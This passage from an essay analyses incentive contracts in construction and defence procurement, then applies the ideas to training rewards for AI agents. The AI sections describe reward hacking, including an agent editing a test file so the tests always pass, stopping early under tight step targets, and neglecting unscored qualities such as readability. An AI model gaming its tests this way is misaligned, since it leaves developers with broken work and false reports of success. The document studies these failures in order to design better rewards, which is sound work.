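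With a share of 70%, the trick would earn the contractor only $1,960, so it wouldn't use it, and the county's loss would be about $2,800. So when a contractor can game the inspection, the best share is lower than the quality of the inspector's work would suggest, but still higher than it would be without the inspector.

The trick might also involve the inspector. *Three Factors* points out that strong incentives put more profit at stake, so a firm has more to gain from winning over its regulator with money, friendship or the prospect of a job. A regulator who learns that a firm's costs are low can do it a favour by ignoring this when setting a fixed price. Reimbursement leaves less room for such favours, at least if the accounting is sound. The essay recommends open procedures and written reasons for decisions, which would make favours harder to hide. For the bridge, the county could choose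 the spots to tap at random on the morning of the inspection and send a second inspector to repeat some of the checks. If that raised the cost of the trick above $3,150, a share of 89% would be safe again.

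## Inflated targets and the record of real projects

A contractor can game the target as well as the inspection. Its fee depends on the gap between the target and the actual cost, and it can widen that gap by spending less or by persuading the client to accept a higher target.

Suppose the bridge repair would cost $500,000 without any special effort, and the contract offers an equal split and a target fee of 8% of the target cost. If the target matches that $500,000, the contractor earns $40,000 and the county pays $540,000. If the contractor then finds $50,000 of savings, it earns $65,000 and the county pays $515,000. But if it persuades the county to set a target of $550,000 and saves nothing, it earns $69,000 and the county pays $569,000. In both of the last two cases, the final accounts show an *underrun* (a cost below the target) of $50,000.

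*Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting* (Fisher, 1968), a RAND Corporation paper, shows that if the target fee is a fraction p of the target cost and the contractor keeps a share s of any savings, each extra dollar on the target earns the contractor p + s, or 58 cents here. Each dollar of real savings earns only s, or 50 cents, and takes some effort to find. Raising the contractor's share makes both more profitable, so it strengthens the incentive to argue for a high target as well as the incentive to save money.

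The contractor may have an honest reason to argue for a higher target, because it wants compensation for the risk of an overrun. A larger fee would be the obvious compensation, but Fisher pointed out that very large profit rates were politically unacceptable in defence contracts. A target somewhat above the expected cost gives the contractor similar protection and attracts less attention. Cross (1966) reports in *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts* that the economist Frederic Scherer, who studied American weapons programmes in the early 1960s, observed target costs rising in bargaining sessions as the two sides moved towards a larger contractor's share.

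A client that reacts by forcing the target down can also do harm. Fisher warned that a contractor with little chance of meeting its target may let quality suffer.

### Finding out what the job should cost

Competition is the simplest defence, because a firm that inflates its target may lose the job to one that doesn't. But in the 1960s the US defence department usually had competing bids only for the development of a new weapon. The winner was almost certain to get the production contracts too, so the department had to negotiate the targets for those contracts with a single supplier.

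A client in this position can make its own estimate. One defence official argued that the department should be able to estimate a new weapon's cost at least as well as any contractor, because it had bought all the earlier ones and each firm knew only its own. Fisher objected that many of the past costs came from cost-plus contracts awarded without competition, so an estimate based on them would include the old waste. Fisher's second objection was that the estimate would reflect the costs of a firm of average efficiency. If an average firm needs $500,000 for the bridge and this contractor needs $460,000, the contractor still receives half of the $40,000 underrun under an unbiased estimate, without doing anything special.

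Australian alliances went further and hired independent estimators to check their targets. *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (Department of Treasury and Finance, Victoria, 2009) examined how well this worked. Four state treasuries had commissioned the study from the consultancy Evans & Peck and the University of Melbourne. The researchers found that the alliance as a whole often chose the estimator, who reported to the firms as well as the owner. The estimator worked for a small fee, while the alliance had almost unlimited resources to prepare its own figures. The owner and the firms could also press the estimator to agree to a number close to the alliance's, especially when they were impatient to start work.

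The estimator usually priced a design that the alliance had already settled. An estimator can confirm the alliance's price for 400 tonnes of steel without asking whether the structure needs more than 300. The researchers therefore recommended that the owner hire the estimator directly and include questioning the scope, design and construction method in the job. They also recommended that owners choose the past projects used for comparison from a full list, since a firm that picks its own comparisons can pick expensive ones.

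Another remedy is to pay two teams to each prepare a design and a target. Two of the 14 alliances that the researchers studied in detail had done this. Their targets were about 5% to 10% lower than those of the others, judging by items that could be compared across projects, such as site overheads, design costs and profit margins. Even with two teams to pay, preparing the targets cost less, by about 2% of the target, partly because the owners had defined the projects better and set a deadline. Owners noticed no loss of trust between the members.

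Two projects are too few to settle the matter. An owner that defines its project well enough to hold a competition might get a lower target even without one. Competitions also take a lot of the owner's time, and contractors may refuse to enter them. Australia was in a construction boom, and many firms told owners that they would join an alliance only if they didn't have to compete on price. The researchers suspected that much of the competition was among owners, who were using generous alliance terms to attract contractors.

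The client can also discourage exaggeration by offering a menu of contracts in which a higher target comes with a smaller share for the contractor. This works as long as the client knows roughly how widely costs can vary and the contractor trusts the client to stick to the menu.

### Changes to the target, and the next target

A good initial target may not last, because the client has to raise it when it orders extra work or when a risk it agreed to bear occurs. By then the client is bargaining with a contractor that is already on site. Fisher pointed out that such a contractor gains by suggesting many changes and pricing them high. The changes carry their own fee and make an underrun more likely.

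Figures that Cross took from the economist John McCall suggest how much this can matter. Among defence contracts with a contractor's share between 2.5% and 15%, increases in the target covered 52% of the growth in cost since the contract was signed. Among those with a share between 25% and 50%, they covered 143%. At these rates, a contract that ended up costing $100,000 more than its initial target would record an overrun of $48,000 if the share was low and an underrun of $43,000 if it was high. Cross noted that several other explanations fit the pattern, so the figures don't prove that contractors with more at stake obtained excessive increases.

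Pricing each change promptly helps, but the client still has only one bidder. A client can also refuse to raise the target for certain risks, as the Channel Tunnel Rail Link did for ground conditions, but it must then offer something in return or expect contractors to ask for a higher target at the start.

Alliances try to avoid such arguments, and the researchers found no dispute that the Australian alliances had been unable to resolve internally. Yet targets rose by an average of 5% to 10% after the parties had agreed them, although extra scope was generally the only permitted reason. An owner can avoid disputes by agreeing to increases it should have questioned.

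A client that uses one job's cost to set the next job's target can create a different problem, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Suppose the county has four similar bridges to repair, pays the same target fee for each, and always sets the next target at the lowest cost so far. On each bridge, the contractor could save $20,000 through extra effort that it values at $4,000. With an equal split, the saving on the first bridge leaves it $6,000 better off. The county then lowers the target by $20,000, and the contractor has to make the same effort on the other three bridges just to finish on target. Over the four jobs, it ends up $6,000 worse off than if it had saved nothing. Its best plan is to wait until the last bridge to make the saving, because the county then has no later target to lower.

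Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, describe something similar in weapons programmes. A defence firm typically makes most of its profit during production. If it finds a way to make the weapon cheaper during development, it may earn less profit on the later production contracts, so it has less reason to respond to a cost incentive in the development contract. The defence department can't easily solve this by cutting production profits, because the prospect of those profits also makes firms compete to develop the best weapon.

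The county could promise to keep the same target for all four bridges. It would then pay too much if the target was too generous, and officials might find the promise hard to defend once the contractor's profits became public. A contractor that expects them to break the promise will hide its savings anyway. Inviting other firms to bid for each bridge would work better, since a rival could undercut a target that the first contractor had kept artificially high. But this isn't possible when only one firm can do the job, as with most weapons in production.

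### Navy ships that passed their ceilings

Once costs pass a cap or a ceiling, the agreed share no longer applies, and a cap on losses can leave the firms with no reason to save money. The client can then raise the target or offer a separate bonus, but a contractor that expects this help has less reason to avoid overruns.

*Navy Shipbuilding* (2017), an audit for the US Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined six fixed-price incentive contracts for 40 Navy ships. Most of the contracts split overruns equally, but for 38 of the ships the Navy accepted a ceiling above 120% of target cost, the starting point that defence guidance suggests. The table covers the 11 ships delivered by December 2015 and uses the targets in force at that date.

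| Ships | Final cost against target | Delivery | Incentives besides the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three expeditionary support ships | 4% to 13% below | On time or early | No |
| Two Virginia-class submarines | About 2% above | Early | Yes |
| Two Littoral Combat Ships | At least 15% above | More than a year late | No |
| Four San Antonio-class transport ships | 27% to 45% above | 15 to 20 months late | Yes |

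Three of the four San Antonio-class ships exceeded their ceilings and the fourth came close, even though these ceilings were among the highest in the sample. Navy and shipbuilding officials blamed an inexperienced workforce, rework and outsourcing. Hurricane Katrina had disrupted the shipyards, and the targets may not have allowed enough for its lasting effects. The builder also had to fix design defects found on earlier ships of the class. Across all the delivered ships, the Navy paid more than $549 million of the cost growth and the builders paid about $430 million.

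The Navy had also added incentives worth more than $700 million to five of the six contracts, and it paid out over $166 million of this on the delivered ships. Some of these incentives rewarded savings that the builder would have partly kept anyway through its share. On four San Antonio-class ships, for example, the Navy offered bonuses for installing pipes and cables before launch, because heavy work cost about 50% more once a ship was in the water. The Navy and the builder later postponed the deadline for the delivery bonus, and the builder met the new deadline although the ships were more than a year behind their original schedule.

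The submarine contract paid an extra bonus if the final cost stayed within an agreed percentage above the target. Suppose the target is 100, overruns are split equally and the builder earns a bonus of 2 for finishing at 104 or less. A builder that finishes at 104 loses 2 through its share and gets 2 back through the bonus, so the Navy pays for the whole overrun. The builder still has an incentive to save, because it would earn more by finishing at 103.

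The contract for the support ships relied on the share alone and had the best results, but that doesn't show that the bonuses in the other contracts did harm. The Navy added incentives to its Littoral Combat Ship contracts partly because earlier ships had gone badly, so bonuses may have gone to the projects most likely to fail. The support ships may also have had generous targets. GAO recommended that the Navy study whether its added incentives worked, because the Navy had never done so across its shipbuilding programmes.

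### Whether American incentive contracts saved money

The US defence department had made much bolder claims half a century earlier. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress in 1965 that moving a dollar of work from cost-plus contracts to incentive or fixed-price ones saved at least 10 cents. His department acted on this belief. Cost-plus contracts with a fixed fee fell from 36.8% of defence procurement spending in 1960 to 10.4% in 1967, according to Fisher.

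Incentive contracts had smaller and rarer overruns. Cross listed ten possible reasons why contractors' shares were related to their results, and only one was that a larger share made contractors work more efficiently. Some of the others involved inflated targets or generous changes. A contractor might also accept a large share only when it expected to finish below the target. People cited the low cost of the Vela satellites, which detected nuclear tests, as proof that incentives worked. Cross found this ironic because a contractor that insists on an incentive contract probably doesn't expect an overrun.

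Another of his explanations is that firms pad their cost-plus contracts. If a firm has one contract of each type and several engineers with nothing to do, it can find work for them on the cost-plus contract, where the government pays their full wages. On the incentive contract, the firm would have to pay a share of those wages itself. Using the engineers on the cost-plus contract makes the incentive contract look more efficient by comparison, but it doesn't save the government anything.

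Cross tested his explanations on Air Force contracts completed in 1964. Among contracts that overran, those with a larger contractor share tended to have smaller overruns, but only after he excluded one contract with a 50% share and a huge overrun. Among contracts that finished below target, those with a larger contractor share tended to have smaller underruns, the opposite of what better efficiency would produce. This second relation was not statistically significant, so it is better read as a failure to find the expected effect than as evidence against it.

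He then estimated how much the government had saved, assuming no targets were inflated. He took the average overrun on cost-plus contracts and subtracted the average overrun on incentive contracts and the contractors' share of any underrun. He also subtracted the extra profit, about 2.5% of target cost, that contractors had historically wanted for accepting a 20% share. This left a saving of 3.5% for Air Force contracts above $1 million that closed between 1959 and 1964, a sample of 371 incentive and 1,526 cost-plus contracts. For those that closed in 1964 alone, the government lost 5%. If some targets were inflated, the true results were worse.

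Fisher (1968), in *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience*, likewise concluded that the underruns had nothing to do with the contracts' incentive features or with better cost control. He thought incentive contracts might make both sides more cost-conscious, but expected larger savings from competition and better government estimates.

Two decades later, GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987) reported less discouraging results. The auditors reviewed 573 fixed-price incentive contracts at six military buying offices and found 62 with a final price. Of these, 27 finished below the target price, 33 above it and two exactly on it. Together they cost $999.4 million against targets of $997.5 million, a difference of 0.2%. The contractor's share made no visible difference. Contracts that gave the contractor 20% of any overrun, for instance, finished anywhere from about 20% below the target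 price to 19% above it.

GAO took the clustering around the targets as a sign that the contracts were working as intended, but it could equally have come from the parties repeatedly adjusting the targets towards the expected cost. The auditors warned that meeting a target doesn't show that the target was fair. They could show that ceilings limited the government's losses, since 13 of the 62 contracts had reached theirs. These were mostly small contracts and made up only 4.1% of the total value.

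They also described an experiment that could settle whether incentive contracts save money. The government would buy identical items at the same time and under the same conditions, some at a fixed price and some on an incentive contract. Nobody had tried it, presumably because splitting an order into smaller lots would raise the price.

Later studies have had to rely on ordinary contracts. Arnold and co-authors, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, found less cost growth on contracts with incentive or award fees, as several earlier researchers had. But they doubted that wider use of such contracts would save money, because contractors could negotiate higher targets and because the Defense Department chose these contracts for less risky work. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) sampled 93 of 597 contracts with award or incentive fees and concluded that the department had paid billions of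 dollars in fees regardless of the results. According to the consultancy Redstone GCI's *DOD report states contract type not key to cost control*, the department's 2013 review found little difference between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in controlling the costs of major programmes.

None of this has made incentive contracts less popular. By fiscal year 2019, fixed-price incentive contracts accounted for almost half of the $65 billion the department committed to major weapons programmes, according to GAO. HSToday, a trade publication, reported that the department had still not assessed whether these contracts kept costs and schedules under control.

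All these comparisons are distorted by selection, because clients don't choose contract types at random. The US defence department uses cost-plus contracts for the most uncertain work and fixed prices for the most predictable. In Cross's data for 1964, the standard deviation of final costs was 25.9% of the estimate for cost-plus contracts and 11.2% for fixed-price incentive contracts. Incentive contracts therefore look good next to cost-plus ones partly because they were used for easier jobs. Comparisons with fixed-price contracts are biased against incentive contracts, and most comparisons with ordinary contracts are biased against alliances, because owners tend to choose alliances for projects that are urgent or hard to define.

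### Australian alliances that finished on target

Most of the American figures compare the final cost with the target, the comparison that target inflation distorts most. A client can also compare the final cost with its first business estimate, made before it chose a contractor, or with the cost of similar projects under other contracts. The Australian researchers made more than one of these comparisons, and the results differ greatly.

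The researchers first surveyed members of public alliances worth more than A$100 million each. Members of 46 alliances replied, and the researchers then examined 14 of these alliances through interviews and project documents. For a business estimate of A$100 million, members on average agreed on an initial target of about A$140 million and later raised it to about A$150 million. The final cost was about 0.5% below the raised target.

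An alliance can therefore report a small saving against its target even when the project costs about 50% more than the government expected at approval. BP's Andrew field, by contrast, cost about £290 million, which was £83 million (about 22%) below its target and about 36% below BP's original estimate. But Andrew became famous because it went so well, so it is weak evidence of how a typical alliance performs.

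The accuracy of the Australian targets is itself suspicious. Final costs were within about 2% of the adjusted target, but the researchers would have expected normal uncertainty about weather, ground conditions and productivity to cause differences of up to 10% or 20%. More careful estimating could explain some of this accuracy, but nobody can predict the number of rainy days that precisely.

The researchers thought three other explanations more likely. Alliance members already had a good idea of the final cost when they adjusted the target, so they may have set it to match their forecast. Savings made early in a project may have disappeared later because some alliances didn't pursue them consistently. And since a large saving might suggest that the target had been too high, some alliances may have spent the money on extra work and left the target unchanged, which is padding if the owner didn't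 need the work. The researchers couldn't establish which explanation was right.

Whatever the cause, very little money changed hands under the sharing formula. With a target of A$150 million, a saving of 0.5% is A$750,000, and firms that kept half of it would receive A$375,000 between them. Adding A$10 million to the target would be worth A$5 million to the same firms if the cost stayed the same. They had much more to gain from negotiating a higher target than from any savings they were likely to make afterwards.

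The researchers compared the alliances' 50% increase over the business estimate with increases of about 20% under traditional contracts and 5% to 10% in public-private partnerships, in which a private consortium typically finances and runs the asset as well as building it. These figures measure how far each group's final costs departed from its first estimates. Because they don't measure what an alliance's project would have cost under another contract, the 50% increase doesn't mean that the alliances wasted a third of their money. Owners often chose alliances because they wanted to start before they had worked out the scope, and a vague early estimate is likely to be too low under any contract. In many cases physical work began before the parties had agreed on the commercial terms.

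This does not directly show how an alliance compares with a similar project delivered in another way, which is the comparison that matters most to a government. The closest evidence is the 5% to 10% difference in target between the two alliances that had competing teams and the rest, but that compares alliances only with each other. The researchers also judged, from experience rather than measurement, that better practice could reduce the final cost of alliances by 5% to 15%.

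The sample has weaknesses too. Nine of the 14 detailed cases were in Queensland, and some business cases and other documents had been lost. Evans & Peck had advised the owner, the firms or the alliance on some of the projects it studied, although it arranged several internal reviews of the findings to guard against bias. All the projects date from the construction boom, when contractors could demand better terms than usual. The gap between the two cost measures is still large, but these weaknesses are a reason not to treat 50% as the normal result of an alliance.

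### What happened to quality

Alliances did better on time than on cost. Construction could start months earlier than under traditional contracts, and most projects met the completion dates in their business cases. Owners' representatives rated quality of work, safety and environmental performance above expectations. Many called their own results outstanding, but the Department of Treasury and Finance, Victoria study defined "outstanding" more strictly, as something nobody had done before, and found little sign of it. The representatives were members of the alliances they were rating, and their ratings couldn't reflect undiscovered defects.

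The best American evidence on quality comes from a 2016 GAO review of Navy and Coast Guard ships. On four ships built under fixed-price incentive contracts with guarantees against faulty work, the government paid 89% of the cost of correcting defects, including a profit for the shipbuilder. The guarantees hadn't improved cost or quality on five of the six ships GAO reviewed.

The hull paint on the *Somerset*, an amphibious ship, began to peel shortly after delivery. The Navy concluded that the builder hadn't prepared the surface properly before applying a second coat, and sent the ship back for repainting. The builder billed the Navy $315,000 for the job, and the Navy paid, according to Defense News' *GAO Navy pays shipbuilders to fix construction defects* (2016). A builder that is paid to redo its own faulty work has little financial reason to take more care the first time.

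These cases show who paid for bad work, but not whether the builder did it to save money, because deliberate quality cutting and honest mistakes look much the same in a repair bill. Padding is no easier to find in the cost figures, and a generous target can hide a lot of it.

None of these studies measured both quality cutting and padding on the same contracts. To do so, a researcher would have to inspect the hidden parts of the work some years later and estimate how many hours the job really needed, for enough similar projects in which the contractor's share differed. Without such data, nobody can tell whether an underrun came from better methods, worse work or an inflated target. The evidence also cannot confirm the bridge model's prediction that an intermediate share does less total harm than either extreme.

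## From payments to training rewards: what carries over to AI agents

No client has built the same bridge several times under different contracts to see which pain-gain share worked best. An AI developer can come close by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. But the results are evidence about sharing contracts only if rewards work like payments, and the two differ in several ways.

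### One reward with three terms

A blended reward for an agent can take the form

R = outcome + λ × process − μ × (effort above a target)

where λ is the process-reward weight and μ is the penalty for each step above the target. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug. The outcome is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A second model reads the agent's steps and scores them for careful work, from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.2. The target is 50 steps and μ is 0.001. An attempt that passes the tests after 120 steps with a process score of 0.7 earns 1 + 0.14 − 0.07 = 1.07.

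The table matches the parts of this reward with contract terms. The process reward has two rows because developers can use it to score the quality of the steps or to count them.

| Part of the reward | Closest contract term | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fee due only if the work passes inspection | None, unless the step changes the result |
| Process reward for good steps | An alliance's bonus pool for workmanship | Depends on the step |
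| Process reward for many steps | Hourly rate under time-and-materials | Raises the reward |
| Effort penalty | Contractor's share of an overrun | Lowers the reward above the target |

To compare μ with a contractor's share, suppose the fix is worth $10 to the developer and each step costs 2 cents of computing. In units where the fix is worth 1, a step costs 0.002. A μ of 0.001 therefore deducts half the cost of each extra step from the agent's reward, just as a contractor with a 50% share bears half of any overrun. The formula gives the agent no share of savings below the target. If it did, an agent that gave up after one step would earn some reward for the steps it saved, even though it had not fixed anything.

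Pain sharing charges for cost, whereas a reward for activity pays for it, as a time-and-materials contract does. The two are easy to confuse because both make the reward depend on the work as well as the result. Suppose the process reward gives the agent 0.005 for every check it runs on its own code. Above the target, a pointless check earns 0.005 and the penalty takes away 0.001. The agent therefore gains 0.004, equivalent to 4 cents, by wasting 2 cents of the developer's money. A contractor on full reimbursement with a fixed fee would only break even on the same waste.

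*Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) describes blended pay for consultants with a similar-looking formula, which adds a fixed fee, a payment for the outcome and a payment for inputs such as hours. The weight on inputs is never negative, so the formula covers time-and-materials but not pain sharing. In the paper's formal model, paying for inputs makes sense because reported hours are noisy evidence of useful effort and the consultant can't pad them. An agent, by contrast, can easily run more checks without doing anything useful.

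A hard limit on tokens, like the ceiling on a time-and-materials contract, restrains an agent only when it gets close to the limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses "contract" to mean a set of limits on tokens, time and money that stops an agent when it reaches any of them. The paper cites a system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A limit would have stopped them much sooner.

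### A model in training cannot turn down the job

Economists give three main reasons for letting a contractor keep only part of each saving: the contractor dislikes risk, it knows more about its costs than the client does, or it might cut quality that nobody measures. The first two raise the client's bill only because the contractor can refuse a job that doesn't pay enough.

A model in training can't refuse its reward scheme, so no extra fee is needed for bearing risk. To see the difference this makes in the formula for consultants, suppose the outcome is four times as noisy a measure of effort as the hours are, with noise measured by variance. The best contract then puts a fifth of its incentive on the outcome and the rest on hours. If the consultant's dislike of risk makes it best to pay only 50 cents for each dollar's worth of effort, 10 cents comes through the outcome and 40 cents through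 the hours. If the consultant doesn't mind risk at all, the best total rises to a full dollar, and paying for the outcome alone works as well as any blend because the client no longer has to compensate the consultant for noise.

Noise still slows training, because the developer needs more attempts before good and bad luck even out. A process reward may also help a model learn from tasks on which every attempt fails. Both are reasons to blend rewards, but they concern how fast the model learns and have no close counterpart in the theory of risk sharing.

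The fixed fee, which persuades a contractor to accept a contract, also has no effect in GRPO training. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so adding 10 to every reward raises the average by 10 and leaves every advantage (an attempt's score relative to its group) unchanged. The developer therefore doesn't need to leave the model a profit for what it privately knows. The developer may still not know how many steps it takes to fix a bug, and so may set too tight a target. A contractor can refuse a price that is too low, but the model can't refuse the task, so training may teach it to stop early or cheat.

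Unlike a fixed-price contractor, the model also bears none of the cost of its own work unless μ is above zero.

The multitask reason carries over to AI agents because it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk or a right to refuse. It applies whenever training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, the score leaves out something the developer wants, and the agent can raise its score at the expense of what was left out. This conclusion is an inference from economic models of people and firms, and training experiments could still show that it matters little in practice.

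Suppose an honest fix takes 120 steps, while changing the test file so that the test always passes takes 20. With an outcome reward alone, both earn 1. Adding the effort penalty from before lowers the honest fix to 0.93 and leaves the cheat at 1, so cheating now scores higher. If the process reward deducts 0.1 for changing a test file, the cheat falls to 0.9 and the honest fix scores higher again. Doubling μ would double the effort penalty and lower the honest fix to 0.86, putting it back below the cheat. As with the bridge, a developer who can detect more of the cheating can penalise effort more heavily without making cheating the better-rewarded option.

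One of the economists' remedies is hard to apply to a model in training. A client worried about quality it can't observe can weaken all the contractor's incentives and rely more on professional pride. But multiplying all of a model's rewards by a tenth has no effect under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The developer can only change the balance between the reward terms or limit how far training moves the model from its earlier behavior.

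Even the balance between the reward terms can be misleading. Suppose, ignoring the process reward, that four attempts all pass the tests, after 40, 50, 70 and 90 steps. With μ = 0.001, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.96, and their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Making μ ten times smaller leaves the advantages unchanged. The outcome term is the same for all four and cancels, so the penalty alone determines which attempts training encourages, however small μ is. Some variants of GRPO avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

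### Paying a company that runs an agent

Most contract models of AI delegation concern a customer who pays a company to run a model. The older theory fits that company much better than it fits a model in training, because the company has electricity bills, keeps what it saves and can refuse a bad contract. A training reward can also be as negative as the developer likes, whereas the standard contract model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) allows only payments of zero or more, because a client can't normally take money from the agent.

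Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) acknowledge in *Teaming Up with AI* that such models partly conflate AI agents with their providers. They point out that paying per token can encourage wordiness, while a flat subscription can encourage a provider to cut quality. As preliminary evidence that agents weigh pay against cost, they cite a decline in the coding agent Claude Code's work on complex tasks. Its creator attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. But people at the company made those changes, so the episode is better evidence about providers than about agents.

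*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a provider that charges for its best model but secretly uses a cheaper one. It proposes paying the provider according to an automated score. Suppose the large model costs a cent more per task than the small one and passes the tests 60% of the time instead of 50%. Using the large model raises the chance of payment by only ten percentage points, so the customer must pay at least 10 cents per pass to make it worthwhile for the provider. If the small model passed only 40% of the time, 5 cents would be enough.

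This explains an odd result in their calculations with Meta's CodeLlama models. The contract for an easy set of programming problems was more expensive than the one for a harder set, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easy set. A customer who didn't know the provider's exact costs had to pay about 15% more to be sure of getting the largest model. For conversation, which another model graded from 1 to 10, one good contract paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and extra for the best. The provider's only choice in these calculations is which model to run. If a model could game the tests, the customer would also pay for answers that passed that way.

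Better evaluation would reduce the payments, but it also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that let the customer look at a cheap signal first and buy a second evaluation only when it is worth the cost. In the main example, a provider can answer questions with one of three OpenAI models, and the cheap signal is whether the answer exceeds 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without further evaluation. The customer has short answers compared with a reference answer and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. If a winning answer is worth $2, the customer ends up 14% better off than under the best contract without a second evaluation.

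The paper also covers coding agents, whose code was given two tests at first and eight more if needed. When the extra tests cost little, the best policy was to run them on code that had passed both initial tests. When they cost more, it was better to run them on code that had failed both, and at a still higher cost, not to run them at all. A developer could apply the same idea in training by saving an expensive review for attempts that pass the tests.

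In theory, the customer could do even better by inspecting very rarely and promising an enormous payment for a good result. Saig and colleagues reject this as impractical because the payments grow without limit. It would also fail in training, because a model learns only from rewards it receives and would learn almost nothing from inspections that almost never happen.

### How large a share buys how much thinking

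Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate the best contract when the agent chooses how many tokens to spend. The quality of its answer is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the number of tokens, M is the highest quality the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the answer's value and pays c per token, measured in the same units as quality.

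The first token raises quality by about Mk, so it earns the agent αMk and costs c. The agent therefore does nothing unless its share exceeds the *activation threshold*

τ = c ÷ (Mk)

Above the threshold, it adds tokens until the next one earns only what it costs, which brings quality to M(1 − τ/α). The customer keeps a fraction 1 − α of the resulting value. Raising α improves the answers but shrinks the customer's fraction, and the customer does best at α = √τ.

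With τ = 0.04, the best share is 0.2. The table gives quality and the customer's part of its value, both as percentages of M.

| Agent's share | Quality | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 92% | 46% |
| 100% | 96% | 0% |

The best share lies between the extremes only because the customer wants to keep some of the value. A developer training its own model gives up no value by setting the reward to the full value of the answer minus the full cost of its tokens. Quality would then reach its efficient level, which is 96% of the ceiling in this economic model. The square-root rule is therefore advice for customers and doesn't justify a partial reward in training.

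The agent may also choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, and it switches to the better one only when the agent's share is large enough. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curve to small open models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. They let a simple learning algorithm choose the model and the number of tokens. In the ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch, the algorithm switched at a share within 16% of the predicted one. For two Llama models on mathematics, for example, the predicted share was 0.37 and the algorithm switched at 0.41. In the other four pairings, it correctly settled on a single model.

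The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers programmed the algorithm to maximize the payoff that the theory assumes and, for the main results, gave it inputs chosen to match the theory's solution. The fitted curves are useful evidence about how quality rises with tokens, but the language models in the simulation only answered questions and did not make the agent's choices. When the researchers asked a stronger language model to make those choices, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

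### Telling a model what it will earn

A customer or developer can also promise a trained model a payment in its instructions. The promise doesn't change the model's training, and it works only if the model acts on it. Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* and found no detectable effect of incentive wording on success. Giving the agent more computing resources, which is not an incentive, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% at 4.8 times the cost.

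Models can respond to incentives when the payoffs are explicit numbers, but a model that understands an incentive may still not follow it. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent could keep a small reward for itself or pay a fee to uncover a danger that threatened another agent. With a fee of 0.10, for example, uncovering the danger left the agent better off only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 switched to paying at close to the predicted share for each of nine fees. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every share and fee tested. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

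Malenfant also used an automated method to rewrite Muse's instructions to raise the team's score. The team's success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid to uncover the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the dangerous one. When that pattern changed, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. The method changed the instructions rather than the model, but it shows how optimizing an outcome score can remove the work the score was meant to encourage.

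### A proof about quality that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable. They adapt the multitask argument to an agent whose work has several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among these qualities, and more effort always improves a quality, but by less and less. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on what the developer wants, which it has absorbed to some extent from training.

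Suppose a program's correctness and readability matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best use of 100 units of effort is 50 on each. Now suppose the score comes from tests that measure only correctness, and the agent gives equal weight to the score and the developer's real wishes. Correctness then has a weight of 1 in the agent's choices and readability a weight of 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, spending 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability.

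The general proof works by contradiction. The agent gives unscored qualities the lowest weight relative to the weight the developer would give them. If it spent the ideal amount or more on one of them, it would have to spend more than the ideal amount on every scored quality, and the total would exceed the fixed budget.

The argument that the developer always loses something is sound, but only if the ideal involves some effort on every quality. If readability mattered so little that the ideal was to put no effort into it, an agent that ignored it would do no harm.

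The fixed budget matters more. In the example, doubling the reward for passing tests would cut the effort on readability from 20 units to 10, because any extra effort on correctness is taken from readability. But an agent can often use more tokens. Suppose its effort is unlimited and the reward deducts the true cost of that effort, set so that the ideal is still 50 units on each quality. The agent then puts 50 units into correctness and 12.5 into readability. Doubling the reward for tests raises the effort on correctness to 112.5 units and leaves the effort on readability unchanged.

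The agent still neglects readability, but a stronger reward for tests no longer makes the neglect worse. The effort penalty now has more influence. Halving it would bring effort on readability back up to 50 units, but the agent would also put 200 units into correctness, four times the ideal. An effort penalty can therefore reduce useful but unscored work as well as waste, and the developer may not notice if the tests still pass.

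A single overall score can solve the problem if it gives each quality the right weight. Wang and Huang argue that it can't, because one number carries too little information about many qualities, but in their own model, an agent scored on correctness plus readability, with equal weights, would divide its effort equally, as the developer wants. The difficulty is finding a score with the right weights. Their proof applies when the score gives some quality no weight.

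Effort on one quality may also improve another. For example, an agent that restructures a program to fix a bug may make it easier to read. Wang and Huang say this overlap would reduce the neglect without eliminating it, but their proof doesn't establish that, because in it each quality depends only on the effort spent on that quality.

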